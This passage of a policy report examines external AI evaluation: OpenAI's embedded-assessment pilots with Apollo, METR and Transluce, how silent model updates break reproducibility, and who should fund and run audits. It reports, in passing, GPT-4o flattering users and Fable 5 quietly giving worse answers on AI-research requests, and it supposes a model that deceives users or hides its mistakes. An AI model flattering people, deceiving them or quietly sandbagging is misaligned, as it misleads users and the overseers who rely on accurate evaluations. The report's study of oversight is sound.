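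OpenAI also has some control over what Apollo can publish from its conversations with employees. If an engineer tells Apollo, for example, that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this an "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. There is a fair reason for the rule, since one employee can be mistaken, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether a true statement reaches the public when Apollo has no other evidence for it.

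METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. METR can set its own priorities within that run and test saved versions of the model. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. OpenAI and METR had reached only a preliminary agreement on the second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

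Transluce has described its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will see raw chains of thought, transcripts from past tests and training, and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's answers, and will explain how those answers affected its conclusions.

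OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive the full findings, including those on internal models that Transluce can't publish.

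These terms are better than those in the 2025 excerpts. Apollo and Transluce can describe the conditions they worked under, whereas the old clause made the contract itself confidential. The assessments are also longer. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier developer that had given outside evaluators more than the Code of Practice's 20 working days, and Apollo will have about four times as long.

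### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, although it considers the pilot a useful first step and hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027. This is better evidence than a critic's opinion, because Transluce has read the agreement and has reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Several of Transluce's leaders had signed the letter that called for access equal to a highly privileged employee's. They accepted less two months later, which suggests that evaluators have little bargaining power when only the developer can grant access.

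In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects to the agreements, saying they give assessors very narrow access. She says only two of the four groups seem able to speak to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack. Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an unapproved employee who approaches it.

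These limits affect what evaluators find as well as their comfort. A new employee learns which systems don't work from colleagues' complaints and chance remarks, but an evaluator who can read only an agreed list of documents has to know in advance what to ask for. Von Arx argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and the employees best placed to do so may not be the ones a company would choose.

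OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and help establish good practice. It said assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that the access would help assessors uncover failures the company hadn't anticipated.

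The reply is partly fair. Nobody has run a programme like this for long, and starting with pilots lets both sides find out which restrictions are necessary. But the AI Evaluator Forum had published its minimum conditions two months before the announcement, so OpenAI had a detailed proposal to adopt or dispute. OpenAI also knew what its chief executive had promised, even without an industry standard. It could have compared each assessor's access with that of an employee doing similar work and explained the differences.

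Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI chose credible partners and no law required it to give them access, but he concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its White House Accord commitments and didn't mention the pledge. Those commitments are much less demanding, so a company can meet them without giving anyone employee-like access.

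Anthropic has promised Faculty access closer to the September pledge than anything OpenAI has agreed to. But Apollo, METR and Transluce have no known business with OpenAI on the scale of Accenture's with Anthropic, so for now the evaluator with the widest promised access has the more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic's proposed trial with METR and other self-funded organisations could combine wide access with greater independence, if the parties agree on terms.

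Other developers have made less specific promises. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter cites supportive posts by Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Google and xAI each agreed under the Accord to hire an external auditor, but doing so wouldn't show that they had accepted embedded evaluators, because an auditor can work without a desk in the building or permission to question staff.

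### Which terms matter most to readers

The right to disclose redactions is probably the most valuable term for readers of a final report. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 evaluations uncover a serious fault, and developers get the fault removed from half of those reports. Readers then see 90 reports that look clean, but 10 of them (about 11%) hide a serious fault, and readers can't tell which. If evaluators can say that a redaction changed their conclusions, readers can set those 10 aside and trust the other 80 more.

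METR and Redwood didn't have this right in the summer pilot, but Apollo and Transluce have it in theirs. The right makes many other restrictions tolerable. If a report states that "OpenAI declined our request for the records of three training runs", readers know how large the gap is and can ask the company about it.

Transluce can't publish results for internal-only models, and this restriction is harder to make up for. Developers' most capable models are often unreleased, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that a model can do damage outside the company before it is released. If Transluce finds that a released model behaves well and an internal one deceives its users, the public report can include only the first result. The board committee will know about the deception and can act on it, but customers and regulators who rely on the public report won't know about it.

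Readers also have difficulty allowing for limits on evaluators' contact with staff. Evaluators can list the requests a developer refused, but not the questions they would have asked if an employee had felt free to tell them about a problem. A short report with no refusals might mean that the company was open, or that nobody told the evaluators where to look. Readers can learn something from how many employees the evaluators spoke to, who chose those employees and whether a manager was in the room.

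Rules about company devices and escorts matter much less to readers, even though they look intrusive, because an evaluator can reach the same conclusion on a company laptop. A fixed delay before publication also does little harm, as long as the report comes out while people are still using the model it describes.

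## What happens to results when a model is updated

A report can go out of date while people are still using the product it names, because a developer can change a model without changing its name. In August 2026 OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the previous version in its coding product, Codex, and in ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes the two versions by their release months, July and August.

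METR published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol in June, so they don't cover the August version, which people were using in ChatGPT in September. OpenAI tested the August version itself and gave it the same risk ratings as the earlier one, which is some reassurance.

### What can change behind a name

A developer can update a model by training it further, which changes its weights, or by changing only the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A new instruction to keep answers short might lower the score on mathematics problems that the model solves best by writing out its steps. Changing the safeguards can also affect results. A new filter that blocks questions about viruses may lower a biology score even though the model's underlying ability is unchanged.

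Tools matter most for AI agents. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI changed the default way its agents service condenses long conversations, according to its *Changelog*. An evaluator who ran the same long test with the same code before and after that date could have been testing two different setups.

Many models also let users choose how much the model reasons before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five settings for that model, from low to max. In its August tests of GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured safety at the lowest settings, which most people use, and dangerous capabilities at the highest. Both choices are sensible, but the safety scores don't show how the model behaves at the highest settings.

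The company running a model can also compress it, usually by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantisation. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller version is cheaper to run but may give worse answers.

A result therefore holds only for the version and settings the evaluator tested, unless there is reason to think a later change didn't affect it. For example, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how they processed images. It kept the models' names the same and advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. The fix probably didn't affect text-only tests, but evaluators could work that out only because OpenAI had described the change.

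### The end of Codex in March 2023

Codex was originally the name of an OpenAI model that wrote computer code. On a Monday in March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model that Thursday.

*OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, an article in AI Snake Oil, the newsletter of Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, counted 96 papers that mention Codex in their abstracts. *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023) estimates that Codex's withdrawal made at least 100 papers impossible to reproduce, and reports a wider search that found more than 800 entries on Google Scholar. These counts are rough, since a paper can mention a model without depending on it.

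OpenAI had offered Codex as a free trial version since 2021, so it had never sold anyone a lasting service. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* that OpenAI advised users to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was supposed to be better at programming. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it was worse in some settings. Even a better model can't help a researcher check a published result, because if it gives a different answer, the paper may have been wrong or the models may simply differ.

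After complaints, OpenAI let researchers apply to keep using Codex. It didn't say who would qualify or how long the access would last. At the time, it kept dated versions of its newer models for only three months.

### Did GPT-4 get worse?

That summer many users believed that GPT-4 had deteriorated. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had dated March and June. One test asked whether a number was prime. Another asked how many "happy" numbers there were in a short range. (A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.)

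| Share of correct answers | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prime numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, happy numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| GPT-3.5, prime numbers | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5, happy numbers | 30.6% | 48.2% |

The prompts included an instruction to think step by step. In March GPT-4 followed it, and its answers to questions about prime numbers averaged 638 characters. In June it did not, and it mostly replied with a single word.

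These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The original tested only prime numbers, so "yes" was always the right answer. In AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor ran the models on 500 numbers that weren't prime. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", both without really testing the number. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but found no evidence that it had lost any ability. A company can change a model's behaviour cheaply with a little extra training, but most of the model's abilities come from the long, expensive training before that.

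Chen and colleagues then added 500 non-prime numbers to their own test, and the March version still scored 84%, well above the 50% it would have scored by always guessing "prime". The two teams tested different numbers, which probably explains why their results seem to conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30, so that the models couldn't take shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the range 1,000 to 20,000, where about 95% of non-prime numbers have such a factor. The March version was probably good at spotting non-primes with small factors and guessed "prime" for the rest.

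The study by Chen and colleagues showed that the product had changed a lot but, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, not that it had lost mathematical ability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later added that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same ability out of the new version. For an evaluator, this matters almost as much as a loss of ability. A safety test built on the March prompts would have given misleading scores in June, and nobody would have known to rewrite it. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) wrote that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here".

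### Checking which model a service runs

Several companies often sell access to the same downloadable model, and any of them can alter it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a cheap way to check. The evaluator takes about 25 prompts and collects some ten answers to each from the original model and ten from the service. The evaluator then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, counts the positions at which they have the same character, and works out three averages:

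distance = (average match within the original's answers) + (average match within the service's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two)

If the service runs the original model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. Suppose instead that the averages are 12, 14 and 9, which makes the distance 12 + 14 − 18 = 8. To see whether chance could explain a distance of 8, the evaluator can repeatedly shuffle the two sets of answers together and recalculate the distance. If hardly any shuffle gives 8 or more, the two models probably differ.

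When Gao and colleagues deliberately altered models, for example by compressing them or adding a hidden watermark to their text, the test typically detected the change 77% of the time. It detected the mildest compression much less often.

The researchers then tested 31 services based on Meta's Llama models that nine companies offered in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. All of Perplexity's services failed, and all of Together AI's passed. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, is a co-founder of Together AI. The researchers also published their code so that others can repeat the test, and each audit cost no more than a dollar.

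A different model isn't necessarily worse, and distance from the original was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on a coding test. But some of the differences were large, with Perplexity's version of one small Llama model about as far from Meta's original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any change that could affect the output.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. On one of them, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini answered mathematics and science questions measurably differently from OpenAI's own. A separate method, which identifies models by their style of answering, gave broadly similar results. Passing the test doesn't prove that a service supplies the model it advertises, because the test covers only the prompts the evaluator tried.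 Evaluators should therefore use the developer's own service where possible and report which service they used.

Outsiders have no original copy of a closed model to compare with. They can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones, which can reveal a change but not its cause. They are also losing some of the controls that would help. GPT-6 Astra doesn't let customers see word probabilities or set the temperature, which determines how random the answers are. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the company removed the temperature setting from its API in October 2026. If a developer changed the default temperature, an outsider could easily mistake the change for new weights.

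### Llama 4 and GPT-4o

Companies sometimes advertise a score from a version of a model that they never release to the public. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had earned that rank with an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that people could not download. Meta had labelled it experimental, but LMArena said the company should have made clearer that it was customised to please voters. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

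The votes were genuine, and the leaderboard correctly measured the model Meta submitted. The mistake was applying the score to every model called Llama 4 Maverick. A leaderboard can prevent this by accepting only publicly available versions or by testing the released version.

Later that month OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but began to withdraw the update within days because the model flattered users excessively and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said afterwards that its standard tests and a trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery. Rerunning old evaluations on the new version would therefore have missed the problem. No outside evaluator could have designed, run and published a new test in the few days the update lasted.

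A product name like GPT-4o can also cover several versions that are available until different dates. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model* reported that one version would leave the API in February 2026. OpenAI lists two others, dated August and November 2024, that customers can use until January 2027.

### How many questions it takes to notice a change

Suppose a model answered 80% of questions correctly before an update and would answer 75% correctly after it. An evaluator who gives each version its own random sample of questions needs

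n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

questions per version. Here p₁ is 0.80 and p₂ is 0.75. The value of z₁ is 1.96 if the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance). The value of z₂ is 0.84 if the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80% power). This gives

n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

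Many tests are smaller than that. Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, for example, has 600 questions.

Giving both versions the same questions usually helps, because a question that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other. The evaluator can then ignore the questions that both get right or both get wrong. If d is the share of questions that only one version gets right, the formula becomes

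n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If only the old version is right on 7.5% of the questions and only the new version on 2.5%, d is 0.10 and the evaluator needs about 306 questions, less than a third as many. If the two versions' results were unrelated, d would be 0.35 and the evaluator would again need about 1,090.

Reusing questions is risky because the developer may have trained the new version on them. The evaluator also needs either saved answers from the old version or continued access to it. Saved answers are enough for repeating the test exactly, but not for adding new questions.

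Long agent tests are too expensive to repeat enough times to detect small changes. On the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 75% would take about 1,090 attempts on each version, but the institute ran only ten. At the illustrative $500 per attempt, the full comparison would cost roughly $1.1 million in total. Evaluators can notice when a model starts or stops completing such an attack regularly, but they can't measure the effect of a small update, so they depend on the developer to tell them about it.

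### What developers offer in late 2026

Developers have improved a good deal since Codex. The table compares the two companies this report discusses most with Meta, whose downloadable Llama models work very differently.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta's Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version names | Dates on many older models, but only an undated name for GPT-6 Astra | Dates on models up to Claude Opus 4.5, but not on newer ones | Separate files for each release |
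| Record of changes | Dated log of API changes | Dated list of withdrawals and removed settings | A downloaded copy stays the same |
| Minimum notice of withdrawal | Six months for general models, three for specialised ones, and as little as two weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models | None needed by anyone with a copy |
| After withdrawal | Paid access in some cases | Anthropic keeps the weights but doesn't offer public access | Anyone with a copy can still run it |

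Downloadable models are by far the best for repeating an evaluation, if the evaluator can afford the computers. A company that modifies its own copy can still mislead its customers, as the Llama tests showed, but the original is available for comparison.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be moving away from model names that include a date. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, lists GPT-5.5 with a date and the GPT-5.6 models without one. An undated name can still refer to a single fixed version, but readers can't tell from the name whether it does. OpenAI's image fix changed results under two undated names, and the change was recorded only in the log.

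OpenAI also offers the name "chat-latest", which by design points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI updated it in June, August and October 2026. The log lists the dates but not how the model's behaviour changed. An evaluator who wants to study what most people use has to test "chat-latest" and record the date of every run, because the model may change between runs.

The August system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI's report on the model's tests and safeguards, is more informative. It includes bad news, such as a statistically significant decline from the previous ChatGPT model on simulated conversations about self-harm, although OpenAI saw no such decline in trials with real users. OpenAI also warns that the scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the scores at launch. Anyone who copies a number from a system card should therefore note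 which card it came from.

Actual notice periods differ from what the general rules suggest. In October 2026 OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, listing no reason for the difference, although its policy is to give at least six months for generally available models. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for Claude 3 Opus in 2025, but since December 2025 it has given 60 to 62 days for every model. However, Anthropic now publishes the earliest date it might withdraw each current model, usually a year after release, which makes studies easier to plan.

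### The minimum an evaluator needs

Evaluators need a version identifier that changes whenever the model's weights, system prompt, default settings or degree of compression change. Ideally, the service would return it with every answer so that evaluators record it automatically. Filters may change too often to be included in the identifier, but the developer could log those changes separately.

Evaluators also need notice of changes, with enough detail to decide which tests to rerun. They could tell from OpenAI's notice about image processing exactly where to look, but a statement like "We improved the model" would not help them.

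The old and new versions should then be available together, so that evaluators can give both the same questions. The 20 working days that Charnock and colleagues give for an outside evaluation would be a sensible minimum. Anthropic gives 60 days' notice, about twice as long, which is enough to rerun a test but not to finish a year-long research project.

Published results can't be checked after a model is withdrawn unless somebody can still run the old version. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own API on 30 November 2026, about fourteen months after its release. OpenAI plans to shut down o3 on 11 December. After that, anyone who wants to repeat the FrontierMath test on which Epoch AI gave o3 a score of 10% will need special access. Evaluators would need the old system prompt and settings as well as the weights, because the weights alone wouldn't reproduce the product that people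 used.

### Cost, security and speed

Developers' main objection to keeping old models available is cost. A model that few people use still occupies expensive chips when idle. Anthropic says it retires models to free up capacity for new ones, and admits that researchers lose access as a result. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives reliability and easier choice of models as reasons for withdrawing older versions.

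This is a good reason to stop offering an old model to everyone around the clock, but an archive for evaluators could open for a few weeks a year. Suppose an old model needs eight chips that rent for $3 an hour each. Running it all year would cost about $210,000, while running it for one week every three months would cost about $16,000. The largest models need more chips, but the ratio between the two costs would be the same. Anthropic already stores its old weights and hopes to make past models public again, and OpenAI sometimes sells continued access to customers. This suggests that an archive is feasible, and a public grant or a shared fund could pay for it.

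Security is a more serious problem. An old version may have weaknesses that the developer has since fixed, and criminals could exploit them if it were available again. A detailed change log could also point attackers to a weakness before every customer has moved to the new version. Developers can address most of this risk by giving only vetted evaluators access to archived versions, on the developer's own computers, and by delaying the details of a security fix. They would still need to announce immediately that the model had changed, so that evaluators didn't keep publishing results for a version that no longer existed.

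Developers also need to be able to act fast. If OpenAI had owed its customers six months' notice before withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, people would have gone on using it until the autumn. OpenAI already makes exceptions to its notice periods for safety and legal compliance, and any rule should include the same exceptions. Even when a fix is urgent, a developer can still give the new version a new identifier, log the change that day and keep the faulty version for evaluators, who have a particular reason to study it.

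## How the parts combine, and which evaluations nobody produces

Governments, foundations, developers and independent researchers each supply some of what an evaluation needs, and if one part is missing, the rest can be wasted. Evaluators may have access to an archived model but not enough money to run it, or a grant but no access to the model they want to test.

### What fails when one part is missing

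In Michigan, state auditors had a public budget and official authority but not the access they needed to properly check an algorithmic system the state was using. The Office of the Auditor General asked the unemployment agency for data on the system, and the agency relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, to produce it. Kalkar and colleagues report that the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely data, which hampered later audits.

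For models that anyone can download, money is scarcer than access. One such model is DeepSeek's V3.2, whose system card mentions no safety tests before release, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, though DeepSeek may have run some without reporting them. Outsiders could download the whole model for free, but seriously testing how much it could help with weapons or cyberattacks takes specialists and a lot of computing power. If nobody pays for such a test, the public won't know whether the model is dangerous, and nobody can recall the copies if it is. Transformer thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but a later model might be.

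In June 2026 evaluators had money and access but couldn't always tell which model they were testing. Anthropic had released one new model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5, the form for general use, had extra safeguards. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused some test questions or passed them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 answers a share f of the questions, the evaluator measures

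score = (1 − f) × a + f × b

where a is Fable 5's accuracy and b is that of Opus 4.8. Suppose a is 80%, b is 50% and f is 0.4. The score is then 68%. If Anthropic loosens the safeguards so that f falls to 0.2, the score rises to 74%, although neither model has improved. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so any score under Fable 5's name would have belonged to Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 also quietly gave worse answers to requests about building advanced AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. An outsider measuring the model's skill at AI research could have got a low score without knowing why. According to the blog jonready, Anthropic said after developers protested that it would make these safeguards visible to users.

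Even an evaluator that has money and access, and knows which version of a model it tested, may be unable to warn the model's users. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic says that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. Suppose a new evaluator finds that a model hides its mistakes from users, and Anthropic doesn't approve the report. Anthropic can still fix the model, but a hospital that has used it for months won't know to recheck the model's past answers.

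METR had all these parts when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. It had its own funding, a named model, non-public material from Anthropic and permission to publish. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic's report doesn't adequately support the claim. METR was reviewing a written argument, which takes less access than a full investigation of a model, but it did publish a conclusion unfavorable to Anthropic.

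### What nine other auditing systems suggest

Governments deciding who should do which part of AI evaluation can draw on how other fields are audited. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine existing auditing systems. Eight were American, covering aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth was the EU's system for large online platforms.

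They divided each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and public bodies check the auditors. Stein and colleagues turned such differences into three steps for deciding who should audit AI:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. It is more critical if outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks are uncertain, the information is sensitive, or checking the company's claims is expensive.
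2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could build them. This matters more when there are many audits to do.
3. Choose the auditor to match. Critical audits go to public bodies or auditors they appoint, and routine ones can go to private firms.

For AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in testing for the gravest risks when the tests need access to a model's internals or to sensitive information. Private firms could run ordinary benchmarks and most audits of companies' management and security, under public oversight.

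The answer depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. Stein and colleagues rated each industry on up to seven factors, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and averaged the ratings. Nuclear cybersecurity scored 2.66, aviation 2.43 and company accounts 1.43. They gave advanced AI a range of 1.7 to 2.86, from a little above financial securities (1.5) to above nuclear cybersecurity. People who disagree about the danger can therefore apply the same steps and reach opposite conclusions.

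The study also describes who does the auditing but doesn't measure whether the audits work. Two of its nine systems cover company accounts and financial securities, where private auditors and rating agencies failed badly before Enron's collapse and the 2008 financial crisis. A government that followed common practice could therefore repeat its faults.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of auditors if AI proves as critical as the riskiest industries. They call this a rough first estimate. They assume that some tests need up to a dozen people per threat, so 100 auditors could work on about eight threats at once.

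### Who should build a test

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues apply similar reasoning to building tests and compare four ways to organise the work. A public institute can build a test alone, which protects secrets but is expensive and doesn't help other evaluators to grow. It can also build the test with hired outside experts, which brings in specialist knowledge but takes more coordination. Grants let outsiders work independently and so experiment more freely, but the funder has less control over quality. A developer can build a test cheaply and expertly but has an interest in the result.

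The paper announces nine criteria for choosing between these options, although it numbers only eight. Four are about the risk:

- how much specialist knowledge the subject takes
- how secret the information is
- how urgently people need the test
- how important it is that the builder wants to prevent the harm

The other four are about the method:

- how much access to the model it takes
- what it costs
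- what technical skills it needs
- how easily others can verify that the test works

Decision-makers then rule out any candidate who can't do the job, for example because they lack a security clearance. Among the rest, they ask who would be fastest and who is independent enough for a risk this serious. If a candidate has a conflict of interest, they also ask whether a public body would notice a bad test, and how soon.

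That last question makes the criteria more useful than a simple rule against conflicts of interest. If a developer publishes a test that anyone can rerun in an afternoon, others will soon find out whether it works, but a test that only the developer can run could be useless for years before anyone noticed.

### Three evaluations, divided by these criteria

The table applies both frameworks to three evaluations. Thurnherr and colleagues discuss an evaluation much like the biological one, but the other two columns apply their criteria to new cases.

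| | Biological-risk test using classified data | Year-long study of chatbot users' wellbeing | Public coding benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who funds it | The government | A public research funder or a foundation | Developers and companies that buy coding tools |
| Who builds it | A public institute, with cleared specialists | University psychologists and statisticians | A university or non-profit, with working programmers |
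| Who runs it | The institute, on a version without safeguards | The university, with chat logs from volunteers and version records from the developer | Anyone, including at least one evaluator independent of the developer |
| Who judges it | The institute, with a check by a second cleared team | An independent scientific panel, whose findings go to a health or consumer regulator | A scoring program, with outside audits of the tasks |

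Under both frameworks, a public institute runs the biological test. Few other bodies can handle the classified data, and many people could die if the test misses a real danger, so independence is worth the extra expense. But hardly anyone can check the institute's work. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with leading developers could build and run the most critical tests for other countries' institutes. An allied institute could also repeat such a test if both governments agreed to share the data.

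The wellbeing study requires no secret information and no access to the model's internals. But it takes a year, so nobody can quickly rerun it, and bias could go unnoticed for a long time. The developer also has a commercial interest in people using the model often. Under the criteria of Thurnherr and colleagues, these are good reasons to keep the developer from designing the study or judging the results.

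The study would also be expensive. Suppose the researchers ask one group of volunteers to use a chatbot as usual and another to use it less, then compare their loneliness after a year. To detect a difference of d standard deviations, with the same 5% significance and 80% power as in the earlier example of a model update, each group needs

n = 2 × 7.85 ÷ d²

people. For a small difference of 0.1, that is 1,570 people in each group. If 30% drop out, the researchers have to recruit about 4,500 in total. Paying each volunteer $20 a month could cost up to $1.1 million before any salaries, whereas the AI Security Institute's £5 million fund gives at most £200,000 per project.

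A coding benchmark is the easiest of the three to leave to private funders. It uses no dangerous information, and anyone with the tasks can check the scoring. Developers and software companies want the results for their own decisions, so public money would do more good elsewhere. The benchmark's builders should still disclose who paid, withhold some tasks from the developers, and record which model answered each task.

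### What developers and outsiders measure

The wellbeing study covers one of several subjects that developers mostly neglect. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Anka Reuel, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

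The researchers scored the detail on each subject from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand and interpret the result. Developers' release reports averaged 0.77, and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers searched for outside studies subject by subject, so a study they found under "bias" was almost certain to cover bias, while a developer's report could score zero on every subject it left out. The scores also measure how fully an evaluation was reported, not how good it was.

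Both developers and outsiders reported most consistently on sensitive content, and people the researchers interviewed linked this to companies' fear for their reputations. Only 15 of the 186 developers' reports (8%) mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators. The average score for detail on environmental impact fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025. The samples are small, but the drop is large, and it can't be because developers didn't know how to report this impact. One interviewee at a for-profit developer said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

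Outsiders make up for much of the missing work on bias, sensitive content and unequal performance, because they can study those by asking a model questions. But they can't work out from its answers how much electricity its training used or what the people who labelled its data earned, so a grant won't help unless the developer releases those figures.

Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations by groups such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR, which mostly cover subjects such as biological security rather than social effects. Their study therefore can't show whether social effects get too little attention compared with catastrophic risks.

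### Frontier models, everyday uses and the order of risks

Kalkar and colleagues argue that the evaluation system now taking shape serves the companies that build the most advanced models and deals mainly with catastrophic risks, while neglecting what happens when schools, employers and public agencies use AI.

Their survey of American legislation partly supports this. Only three of the eight laws and proposals it covers focus on catastrophic risk, but those three include the only two it lists as mandatory for developers, the Illinois law and the federal FRONTIER Act. Connecticut's programme covers a wider range of harms but is voluntary for companies. Kalkar and colleagues also describe a draft bill that Anthropic gave to Congress, which would have the government act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of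 control. That threshold would exclude small harms to many people, such as a tutoring program that taught a million children slightly worse.

New kinds of access follow the same pattern. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers three main subjects for evaluators who work inside a developer: how the company monitors its AI agents, how it secures them, and whether its models pursue the aims people intend. A school would not learn from any of these assessments whether an AI tutor works in its classrooms.

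Two of the paper's four authors run a project on testing AI in real use, so they have a stake in the argument. But a school can't learn everything it needs from a model's developer, because the tutor's effects also depend on the company that built the product, the teachers and the pupils. Kalkar and colleagues point out that often nobody collects information on how people use such systems.

There is still a good case for putting the gravest risks first. A school can stop using a bad AI tutor, and a court can compensate someone who lost a job unfairly, but nobody can undo a pandemic. Ordinary harms also tend to show up in complaints and lawsuits, whereas a test may be the only warning of a biological attack. The danger is less remote than it was. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but said this was much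 less clear than for earlier models. It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place.

This is a reason to fund the biological test before the wellbeing study if there is money for only one. But each extra test of the same danger will probably reveal less than the one before, so the first wellbeing study shouldn't have to wait for ten biological tests. The two studies compete mainly for money rather than staff, since a psychologist who studies loneliness is unlikely to know how to test for nerve agents. At about $1.1 million plus salaries, the wellbeing study would be cheap compared with the UK AI Security Institute's planned £60 million a year.

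### Work that no source has much reason to do

Some evaluations would still be missing even if every source did its part. Public institutes concentrate on security, foundations on the risks they care about, and developers on tests they need for their own decisions. Independent researchers protected by a safe harbour can choose any subject but usually have little money.

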